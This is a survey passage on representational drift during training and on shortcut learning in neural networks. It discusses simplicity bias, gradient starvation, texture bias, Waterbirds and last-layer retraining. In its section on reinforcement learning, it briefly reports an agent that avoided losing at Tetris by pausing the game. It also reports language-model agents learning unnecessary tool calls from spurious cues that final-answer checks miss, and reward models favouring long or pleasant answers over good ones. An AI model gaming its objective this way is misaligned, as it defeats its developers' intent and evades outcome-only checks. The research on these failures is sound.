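In Wilam's results, the carriers changed more and more slowly, whereas a free random walk would proceed at a steady speed under a constant learning rate. The weights of the one layer Wilam examined behaved similarly. With an optimiser like Adam, each step moves a weight by about $\eta$, so $D$ independent steps would move it about $\eta\sqrt{D}$. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 0.65 of this distance early in training and only 0.30 late. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as if something confined the weights to a shrinking region.

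The carriers of common constructs also didn't change more slowly than those of rare ones, contrary to what Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory would suggest. The median correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07. Wilam counts this prediction as refuted, but the test may be weaker than it looks. By the theory's formula, a stimulus that makes up 1% of the inputs drifts only about 1.25% more slowly than the rest, and most Python constructs are probably rarer than that. The formula also describes a small linear network with a different optimiser.

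These data don't show whether the learning rate matters. In a separate branch of training, the developers gradually lowered the learning rate and changed the mix of training data at the same time. The carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly in this branch. The loss also fell further at some positions where it had seemed to reach its minimum, so that minimum applied only to the earlier training conditions.

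One result looks more like the directed drift that Ratzon and colleagues describe. For 148 of the 169 constructs, the overall size of the neurons' response shrank during training, and for 90 of them it later stopped shrinking. This is only a resemblance, because Wilam didn't measure whether the loss became flatter.

Neurons shared by many constructs changed least, which is evidence against another explanation, that the model was still learning other things and these displaced the carriers. If that were so, the shared neurons should have changed most. Wilam favours a combination in which gradient noise moves the model among many equivalent ways of doing the same job, and something unknown increasingly limits how far it can move. Separating the explanations would require training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The evidence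 so far comes from one run of one model, tested on artificial Python programs.

### Studies that found stable neurons

Wilam also discusses several studies that seem to show representations settling. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reported that over 80% of universal neurons, those with a close counterpart in networks trained from other seeds, persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed the parts of Pythia models that make verbs agree with their subjects. Accuracy settled by step 2,000. The attention heads involved kept changing afterwards, but the number of neurons involved shrank from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then stayed in the circuit. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one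 set of features for several checkpoints at once, and found that features consolidate during training.

Wilam answers that these studies measured different things. A few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on the output may stay the same while thousands chosen for how strongly they respond keep changing. A crosscoder can also recognise a feature even if the neurons that represent it have changed. This is plausible, but the size of the set can't be the whole explanation, because Wilam found nearly the same rate of change with only the top 1% of neurons. It may matter more that Yao, Boguraev and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the output. Wilam could check this by tracking only the carriers whose removal does the most damage.

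Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to Wilam's result in a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Wilam, the top 1% of neurons for a set of facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

### Drift while learning new tasks

Networks that go on to learn new tasks have a further reason to drift, and how much they do depends on how the training protects the old tasks. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five kinds of object, and compared ordinary training with three methods of preventing forgetting:

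- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k-\theta_k^*)^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_k^*$ is the old value of weight $k$, $F_k$ estimates its importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This almost froze the representations, but the network learned later tasks poorly.
- Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving its old outputs on the new images. The hidden layers are free to change, and they drifted moderately.
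- Replay, which rehearses stored examples, preserved the old tasks best overall, while their representations drifted steadily.

The methods weren't equally good at learning or remembering, so the comparison doesn't show how much drift each would cause at the same level of performance.

With the two methods that allowed drift, later layers changed more than earlier ones. Under replay, images of the same class stayed clustered while the clusters moved. The similarities between images, compared across checkpoints using CKA, were also much more stable than the activations. A rotation would produce roughly this pattern, though Si and Qin didn't test whether one could undo the drift.

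They also trained a recurrent network on 18 simple cognitive tasks, such as comparing two stimuli after a delay. With replay, it stayed at least 95% accurate on nearly all of them. The neurons kept their overall level of activity better than their timing. From the first checkpoint to the last, the correlation fell to 0.63 for the neurons' average activity levels and to about 0.43 for a neuron's time course during a trial.

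Van der Veldt and colleagues hypothesize that the changes that cause drift help a network learn, although the drift itself doesn't. Networks trained on many tasks in a row gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, possibly because their weights move too far from their initial values. They point out that the usual remedies, such as resetting some weights or adding noise, should also change how the network represents old tasks. These remedies don't prevent forgetting on their own, but combined with replay, they might give a network that keeps learning and remembers old tasks while its representations drift.

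Si and Qin found that new tasks became harder to learn when they held the first task's representation in place, which fits this view but doesn't prove it. Their method may have restricted the weights in general, and a gentler one might prevent drift while interfering less with new learning. Evidence from animals is mixed too. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice that explored new environments showed slower drift in their representation of a familiar one.

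## What is shortcut learning?

Two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, can have equal test scores and still follow different rules on other inputs. Research on shortcut learning is about which of these rules a network learns, and why it often isn't the one its developers intended.

### Four sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the previous one. In the training pictures of their toy example, white stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and white moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars.

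| Set | What its rules get right | A rule that gets this far but no further |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | possibly nothing | answer "star" if there is any white pixel |
| Training solutions | the training pictures | memorise each training picture |
| I.i.d. test solutions | also new pictures from the same distribution | go by location, or count the white pixels |
| The intended solution | also pictures that differ systematically | (go by shape) |

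Shortcuts are rules that work on an i.i.d. test but fail on pictures that break the pattern in the training data. In the i.i.d. test, an object's location, pixel count and shape all predict the right answer, so a high score doesn't show which of them a network uses. Randomising the objects' sizes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and randomising their positions makes the location rule fail. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers that did very well on the i.i.d. test, but did no better than guessing once location no longer predicted the answer.

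The network may have learned to use location because it is easy to compute. A single weighted sum can separate the stars from the moons by location if every pixel in the top-right and bottom-left quarters has a weight of +1 and every other pixel has a weight of −1. A star of 50 white pixels then scores +50 and a moon of 40 scores −40, a gap of 90. Counting white pixels is also a weighted sum, but the gap is only 10. Recognising a shape wherever it appears takes more than one weighted sum.

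A pneumonia classifier that Zech and others described in 2018 worked well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital was enough for fairly good predictions.

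Suppose hospitals A and B contribute the same number of scans, and 40% of the scans from A and 5% of those from B show pneumonia. A classifier could use no information about the lungs and give every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low score. It would still rank a random pneumonia scan above a random healthy one about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The result would be about the same on a random held-out sample from A and B. At a third hospital, where every scan gets the same score, it would fall to 50%.

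### Where shortcuts come from

A network can learn a shortcut only when the training data contains a feature that tends to occur with the correct label. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a network can identify most cows by detecting grass. One network labelled an empty green landscape as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps, because most of the new cow photographs will also show grass.

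Shortcut learning also requires a learning method that can exploit shortcuts in the data. Training rewards a classifier for separating the categories in its data, and any feature that does so is good enough. The network can identify cows without learning what a cow normally looks like, or how its outline, legs and coat fit together. In extreme cases, its decision depends on a single pixel that happens to indicate the category. Similarly, animals that have learned that a flash of light means food sometimes fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal means food too.

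Which feature a network settles on depends on its inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues divide into four components:

- The architecture: a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which makes location hard to use. It could not have taken the location shortcut in the toy example.
- The training data: developers can sometimes block a particular shortcut by altering the training examples.
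- The loss function: cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works.
- The optimiser: gradient descent favours simple functions, and a high learning rate favours simple patterns that many examples share.

A network that takes a shortcut still generalises, but not in the way its developers intended. The star-and-moon network applies its location rule to a moon at the top right just as it does to a star there. Image classifiers have confidently labelled an abstract pattern as a guitar, presumably because it shared some curves or lines with guitars. So a network that fails an out-of-distribution test may still have learned something that carries over to new inputs.

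A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Rats in one experiment navigated a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, while the experimenters thought they were using subtle differences in colour. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this as "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", arguing that researchers shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if its results can be "adequately explained by shortcut learning". One way to apply this is to give the test to a system that can't have the ability. If a model can answer questions about a film without access to the film, a good score on those questions is weak evidence of understanding films.

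They also give three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The test data must differ systematically from the training data. There must be a well-defined right answer, which rules out asking a photo classifier to label white noise. And the test should be hard for most current models. The third condition keeps tests informative, but it means you can't use the results to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

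### Why do simple features win?

Two papers from 2020 tried to explain why training prefers the easy feature. Both studied the small networks and image classifiers of the time.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. One cut is enough if one class has positive values and the other negative ones, while two classes that alternate in five bands require four.

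They then built images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit was a 0 and the photograph a car, and in the other the digit was a 1 and the photograph a truck. Four kinds of image network all reached 100% accuracy. When the experimenters shuffled the digits between images, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, neither the networks' answers nor their confidence changed. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when it had only the photographs to use.

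Neural networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more reliable. Shah and colleagues made artificial data with one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and many more complex, seven-band features that could give 100%. Small fully connected networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Without that feature in the data, the same networks reached 100%. The preference for simplicity lowered accuracy even on i.i.d. data, so it can cause problems other than shortcuts as Geirhos and colleagues define them.

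Shah and colleagues also proved that training a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of this data makes the weights on the simple feature roughly $\sqrt{d}$ or more times as large as those on a three-band feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature hardly change from their random starting values.

All this evidence comes from data whose features researchers defined in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note this limitation and define simplicity bias rigorously, but they establish the bias only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for a network than another's.

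The other 2020 paper, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020), describes how learning one feature can stop a network from learning another. Let $m$ be the margin on a training example, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss for two classes, and the strength of the learning signal it produces, are

$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad -\frac{dL}{dm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

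The signal is 0.5 at $m=0$ but only 0.0067 at $m=5$, about 75 times weaker. The same factor scales the signal that every weight in the network receives from this example, so once an easy feature has raised the margin to 5, the example provides almost no signal for learning anything else.

If a linear classifier starts with zero weights and is trained on two features that always appear together, one twice as strong as the other, the strong feature's weight grows twice as fast. Each unit of that weight also adds twice as much to the margin, so the strong feature contributes four times as much as the weak one. When the margin reaches 5, the weak feature accounts for only 1 of it, whereas it would have to account for all 5 if it were the only feature.

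Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the trained network's response to $j$. They prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in very wide networks where training is nearly linear. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "starvation" for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

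One remedy is to penalise large outputs instead of large weights, so that a network gains less from growing more confident in one feature. In a test on coloured digits, the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data, while the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in both. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test data, and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%. A network that saw only greyscale digits scored 73.0%.

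The penalty didn't remove the shortcut. When the experimenters showed the networks colours without digits, both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The penalised network's predictions from colour were much less confident, and the digit's shape could override them. But Pezeshki and colleagues had tuned the penalty using the test data, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut couldn't do.

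One view of shortcut learning uses the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. On this view, learning the arrows is a problem only because nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess. If the arrows are also there at test time, ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting.

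Both papers mainly explain which features a network uses to produce its answers. The next section covers the separate question of whether the hidden layers still represent features the network doesn't use.

### Are image classifiers biased towards texture?

In the best-known example of a shortcut, image classifiers recognize objects by texture instead of shape. Standard networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The main evidence comes from cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and others introduced. An algorithm applies the texture of one object to the shape of another, and experimenters count how many of a network's classifications match the shape ($n_s$) and how many match the texture ($n_t$). The shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$.

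In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize both these images and the original experiment. The painted textures often include pieces of the other object's outline. They also cover the background, so a picture contains more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The participants chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

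Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| Feature reduced | Method | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | shuffle a 3×3 grid of pieces | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | shuffle a 6×6 grid of pieces | 76% | 28% | 62% |
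| Texture | smooth surfaces but keep edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | convert to greyscale | 100% | 92% | 95% |

They conclude that these networks are not inherently biased toward texture and rely mostly on local shape. Better training reduced that reliance in a ResNet-50, but some other architectures still relied heavily on local shape.

However, the two methods measure different things. Cue-conflict images test which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. Removing a feature tests how well the network classifies images without it when the remaining cues still indicate the right answer. A network might easily recognise a cat without seeing its fur, but still label it "elephant" when it has an elephant's skin. So these results are strong evidence against the claim that classifiers need texture, but weaker evidence against the claim that they follow texture when cues conflict.

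Burgert and colleagues also removed shape more thoroughly than texture. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference alone would make shape look more important. They acknowledge that their methods only reduced features and that shuffling adds artificial edges. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both saw the same altered pictures.

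Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both methods. Cue-conflict studies usually consider only a short list of possible answers. When Kim and colleagues allowed answers from convolutional networks' full set of labels, the top answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. About three-quarters of the answers matched neither. The shape-bias ratio doesn't show this because a network that scores 8% for shape and 2% for texture gets the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. They object that Burgert and colleagues' method also relies on ratios and doesn't fully account for fine texture.

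Kim and colleagues test networks on separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, from categories that people can recognise by either one. They measure how high the right label ranks among all of a network's possible answers. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. But because the test shows the cues separately, it doesn't reveal which cue a network follows when the two conflict.

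Nobody appears to have published a direct defence of the texture account since. It now looks doubtful as a general claim about how image classifiers work, although the original observation about conflicting cues may still hold. The definition of a shortcut and cases like the pneumonia classifier don't depend on the texture account.

Reliance on texture also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images did much worse without texture, and that many networks trained on medical images did much worse without colour. In those fields, texture and colour may be what a network should use.

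### Who decides which rule is the intended one?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task had been to sort X-rays by hospital, the metal token would have been a good feature. One could therefore object that "shortcut" is just a name for any rule a researcher dislikes.

Sometimes no single rule is the right one. In the number game, a psychology experiment, people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them. *CogGym* (2026) reports that when the numbers were 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of the 11 participants thought 41 was likely to belong. Three leading language models said yes every time, because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have weighed that rule against others, such as numbers in the teens and thirties. This example is one of the cases where models and people disagreed most, so it isn't typical. Still, it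 would be strange to call the models' rule a shortcut when nothing in the task shows it to be wrong.

People take shortcuts too, so human judgement doesn't settle the matter either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems so that the right answer was different. People and 46 open-weight language models made similar mistakes. People who got a problem wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong again, so inattention doesn't fully explain their errors.

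I.i.d. and o.o.d. tests make the definition of a shortcut less arbitrary than the objection suggests. A developer who wants a pneumonia detector for use in new hospitals can collect scans and confirmed diagnoses from new hospitals and test the classifier on them. The choice of test reflects the developer's purpose, but whether the classifier fails is a matter of fact. Still, because a shortcut is a mismatch between the rule a network has learned and the developer's purpose, nobody can identify one by examining the network alone.

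### Agents that search for the wrong reason

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Some of these actions can be shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

Language-model agents learn through reinforcement learning when to call tools such as web search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from running code. They attached a meaningless cue to every factual question. In one version, the cue was a tag that looked like a label from a web index.

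They then gave the model mathematics questions with and without the cue. If $x$ is a question, $a$ the cue and $\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid\cdot)$ the share of questions on which the model searches, the effect of the cue is

$$\Delta=\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid x,a)-\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid x)$$

On school mathematics problems, the web-index tag raised the share of questions on which the model searched from 0.9% to 40.1%, a $\Delta$ of 39.2 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without) because the model could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Anyone who checked only the final answers would have missed the shortcut. Other cues lowered accuracy more. For example, after training with an instruction to put the answer between special markers, the model scored 81.6% on the same problems with the instruction and 93.4% without it.

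With this second cue, Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably it went with factual questions in training:

| Share of training examples with the cue that went with search | Extra searches on harder mathematics (percentage points) | Extra searches on school mathematics (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
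| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanished below 80%. The small values that remain are about what they found in a model trained without any cue. They ran each condition with only one seed and for only 30 training steps, so the drop may occur elsewhere in other models or with longer training. (A later section covers how much shortcuts vary from seed to seed.)

The model seemed to learn a shortcut to a tool only once it was good at using that tool. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Attaching programming cues to the mathematics questions caused almost no unnecessary code on one set of factual questions and had only small effects on another. The cue's meaning also mattered, since attaching the programming cues to the factual questions instead raised unnecessary searches by at most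 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using tools, but this is more of a hypothesis than a finding because they tested only two tools and one model.

Rewarding the model's decision whether to call a tool, as well as its answer, removed the shortcut. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points. Unnecessary searches fell to almost zero, with no clear loss of accuracy. This worked without anyone specifying the cue for the judge, but it requires a judge that can recognise an unnecessary call.

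Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers and are often used to train language models, can also learn shortcuts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can come to favour long, well-formatted or pleasantly worded answers regardless of quality. The paper's 4-billion-parameter reward model, trained in the usual way, picked the better of two answers 91.3% of the time on the easy part of a benchmark. On the hard part, where surface features are a poor guide, its accuracy was 41.3%, worse than chance. Giving less weight to training examples on which its preference depended on surface features raised its accuracy on the hard part to 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

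### Do the strongest models still take shortcuts?

It is hard to say what counts as out of distribution for a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers can instead ask several versions of the same question and see whether a small change makes the model answer wrongly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. They tested 18 models, including the latest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

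The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Some of that drop comes from the stricter scoring, since a single mistake in 16 answers fails the whole group.

Only 8% of the errors look like shortcuts. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors make up less than 1% of all the answers the 18 models gave. Another 73% of the errors were mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the errors.

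Failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, and when the better models failed any of the four, they usually failed just one. A model that lacked the ability being tested should fail several. The errors were also systematic. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it must have got nearly all its missed questions wrong almost every time. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models did.

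These particular variants may mislead many models because the models share a shortcut or because an object is hard to see. Kelly and colleagues didn't try to separate the two explanations. Doing so would take further variants that change only the suspected cue, as Yang and colleagues did with their tags. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already failed, so it can't measure how common shortcuts are in everyday use.

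## When a network takes a shortcut, does it still represent the intended feature?

When a network relies on a shortcut, its hidden layers may have lost the intended feature, or they may still represent it while the last layer gives it too little weight. We call a feature present in a layer if a probe can predict it from the layer's activations, and used if changing the feature changes the network's output.

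Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds and has two hidden neurons. The first neuron's activation, $b$, is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. The second neuron's activation, $g$, is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The network outputs "waterbird" when $b+3g$ is positive. A waterbird on land gives $1-3=-2$, so the network gets it wrong. The hidden layer represents the kind of bird, but the last layer gives the background more weight, so the background determines the output whenever the two disagree. Changing the last layer's weights from $(1,3)$ to $(1,0)$ fixes this. If both neurons encoded only $g$, no change to the last layer could make the network tell the birds apart on the same background.

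If a network that takes a shortcut still represents the intended feature, anyone reusing its representation may need only to train a new last layer on a small set of suitable examples. Otherwise, they have to retrain the earlier layers too.

### Waterbirds

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and others made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, the background matches the kind of bird in 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%. A classifier that looks only at the background would therefore score:

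- 95% on an i.i.d. test
- 50% on a balanced test, in which half the backgrounds match
- 0% on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water

Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. This classifier's worst-group accuracy is 0%, no matter how high its i.i.d. accuracy is.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on versions of this dataset with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey:

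| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched images could recognise the birds when the background was removed. Much as in the toy example, the networks' output for a whole picture was close to the sum of their outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

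However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. They may have kept a feature from that training, which is easier than learning it while a shortcut is available.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could read the core feature from the last convolutional layer almost as well as if there had been no shortcut. When the top digit always matched, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new classifier could still read the core feature well if that feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. So the core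 feature can be missing when the shortcut is perfectly reliable and much simpler.

### Retraining only the last layer

These results led Kirichenko and colleagues to a simple repair, which they called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network in the usual way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.

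They tried it on four standard datasets, including CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among women in the training data. The MultiNLI task is to judge how two sentences are related, and words like "never" tend to appear with contradictions. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

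| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because a shortcut helps on data like the training data. In 2022 these worst-group results were about as good as those of the best methods that retrained the whole network.

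Retraining only the last layer was less effective at getting a network to use shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with the original textures removed raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%.

Later studies have narrowed the claim in the paper's title. LaBonte and others reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this and found no improvement when the held-out examples had the same balance between groups as the training data. Where retraining did help, it was mainly because the held-out examples were better balanced.

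Balancing a dataset by class can unintentionally increase the share of a rare group. In CelebA, blond men make up 1% of the images and blond women 14%. Balancing only the two hair colours, so that blond people make up half of the set, raises the share of blond men to about 3.3%.

Hill and colleagues' result is consistent with the claim that the core feature is present, since a new last layer can only use what the earlier layers supply. But it does mean that retraining the last layer can't identify the intended feature without examples in which the shortcut fails.

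Other studies found that some reliance on the shortcut remains after the last layer is retrained. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* It could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the network remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

The layers just before the output can mix the intended feature with the shortcut. Many image networks average each neuron type's activations over the whole picture before the last layer. If the same type of neuron responds to a stroke of a digit in one corner and to the edge of a car elsewhere, the average no longer shows which of them was there. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) tested this on photographs with digits added as a spurious feature, using a score that rises as the spurious feature loses influence on the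 output. A new last layer raised the score from 69.9% to 81.6%, so some of the influence remained.

The way linear classifiers learn is another reason. Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. If a feature's activations have standard deviation $s$, it needs a weight of $c/s$ to contribute an amount $c$ to the output, which adds $c^2/s^2$ to that sum. A spurious feature whose standard deviation is five times the core feature's therefore adds only 1/25 as much for the same contribution. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by whitening the activations, rescaling and decorrelating them so that they vary equally in every direction.

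In simulated data, the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and varied about five times as much as the core feature. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. It also improved robustness on standard benchmarks without anyone having to know what the shortcut was. But it relies on the spurious feature varying more than the core feature. If the core feature varies more, whitening removes a useful advantage.

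### Which features do networks keep?

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on artificial pictures in which they controlled each object's shape, texture and colour. They then trained linear probes for all three features, including any that the network's task did not require.

In related pictures of large letters made up of small letters, even a probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with about 4% by guessing. So a probe that beats chance doesn't show that training taught the network anything about a feature, and the probe's accuracy on an untrained network is a better baseline.

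Compared with that baseline, training made the feature needed for the task easier for probes to decode and the other features harder, though still decodable above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, probes also decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, some AlexNet layers represented shape less clearly after training than before.

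A second experiment used strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single weighted sum could extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No weighted sum can compute XOR. The network preferred the easy feature once it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time.

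In this experiment, probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and even non-linear probes did little better. Probes could still partly read the individual inputs, so the network had kept some information about those inputs but not the combination that defined the feature.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks to report both features. These networks' representations closely resembled, by RSA, those of networks trained only on the easy feature. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score even when only one represents the harder, intended feature.

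### Where in the network does the feature get lost?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image networks into six blocks of layers, the last containing only the final linear layer. They trained one network on clean data, in which the spurious feature was useless, and another on skewed data, in which it nearly always matched the label. They evaluated both on the same clean test set. Let $\mathrm{er}(C)$ and $\mathrm{er}(S)$ be the test error rates of the networks trained on clean and skewed data, respectively.

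To find out what the first $i$ blocks contribute, they combined early blocks trained on one dataset with later blocks trained on the other:

$$\text{forgetting}_i=\mathrm{er}(S_{1..i},\ \text{rest clean})-\mathrm{er}(C)$$
$$\text{encoding}_i=\mathrm{er}(S)-\mathrm{er}(C_{1..i},\ \text{rest skewed})$$

Forgetting is the damage that remains when every later block learns from clean data, so it measures how much of the core feature the early blocks have lost. Encoding is the damage that clean early blocks prevent, so it measures how much skewed early blocks increase the later blocks' use of the shortcut. The later blocks train at the same time as the early ones, so they can adapt gradually, as in ordinary training.

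For a ResNet-18 that they had fine-tuned on Waterbirds from ImageNet weights, the extra damage from each further block, as a percentage of $\mathrm{er}(S)-\mathrm{er}(C)$, was:

| Block | Encoding of the spurious feature | Forgetting of the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 28.6 |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.4 | 67.0 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. "Shallow" is relative here, since block 5 adds the most encoding in this network. The location also varies by feature, with networks encoding a digit stamped on the picture in earlier layers than a person's gender. A repair aimed at particular layers might therefore work on one dataset but not another.

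The last row partly supports last-layer retraining. A last layer has no later layers to pass a feature on to, so its "forgetting" is a failure to use the features it receives. The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the datasets and architectures fine-tuned in this way. Retraining that layer on clean data would recover this share, but the remaining 12% to 33% of the damage is in the features themselves.

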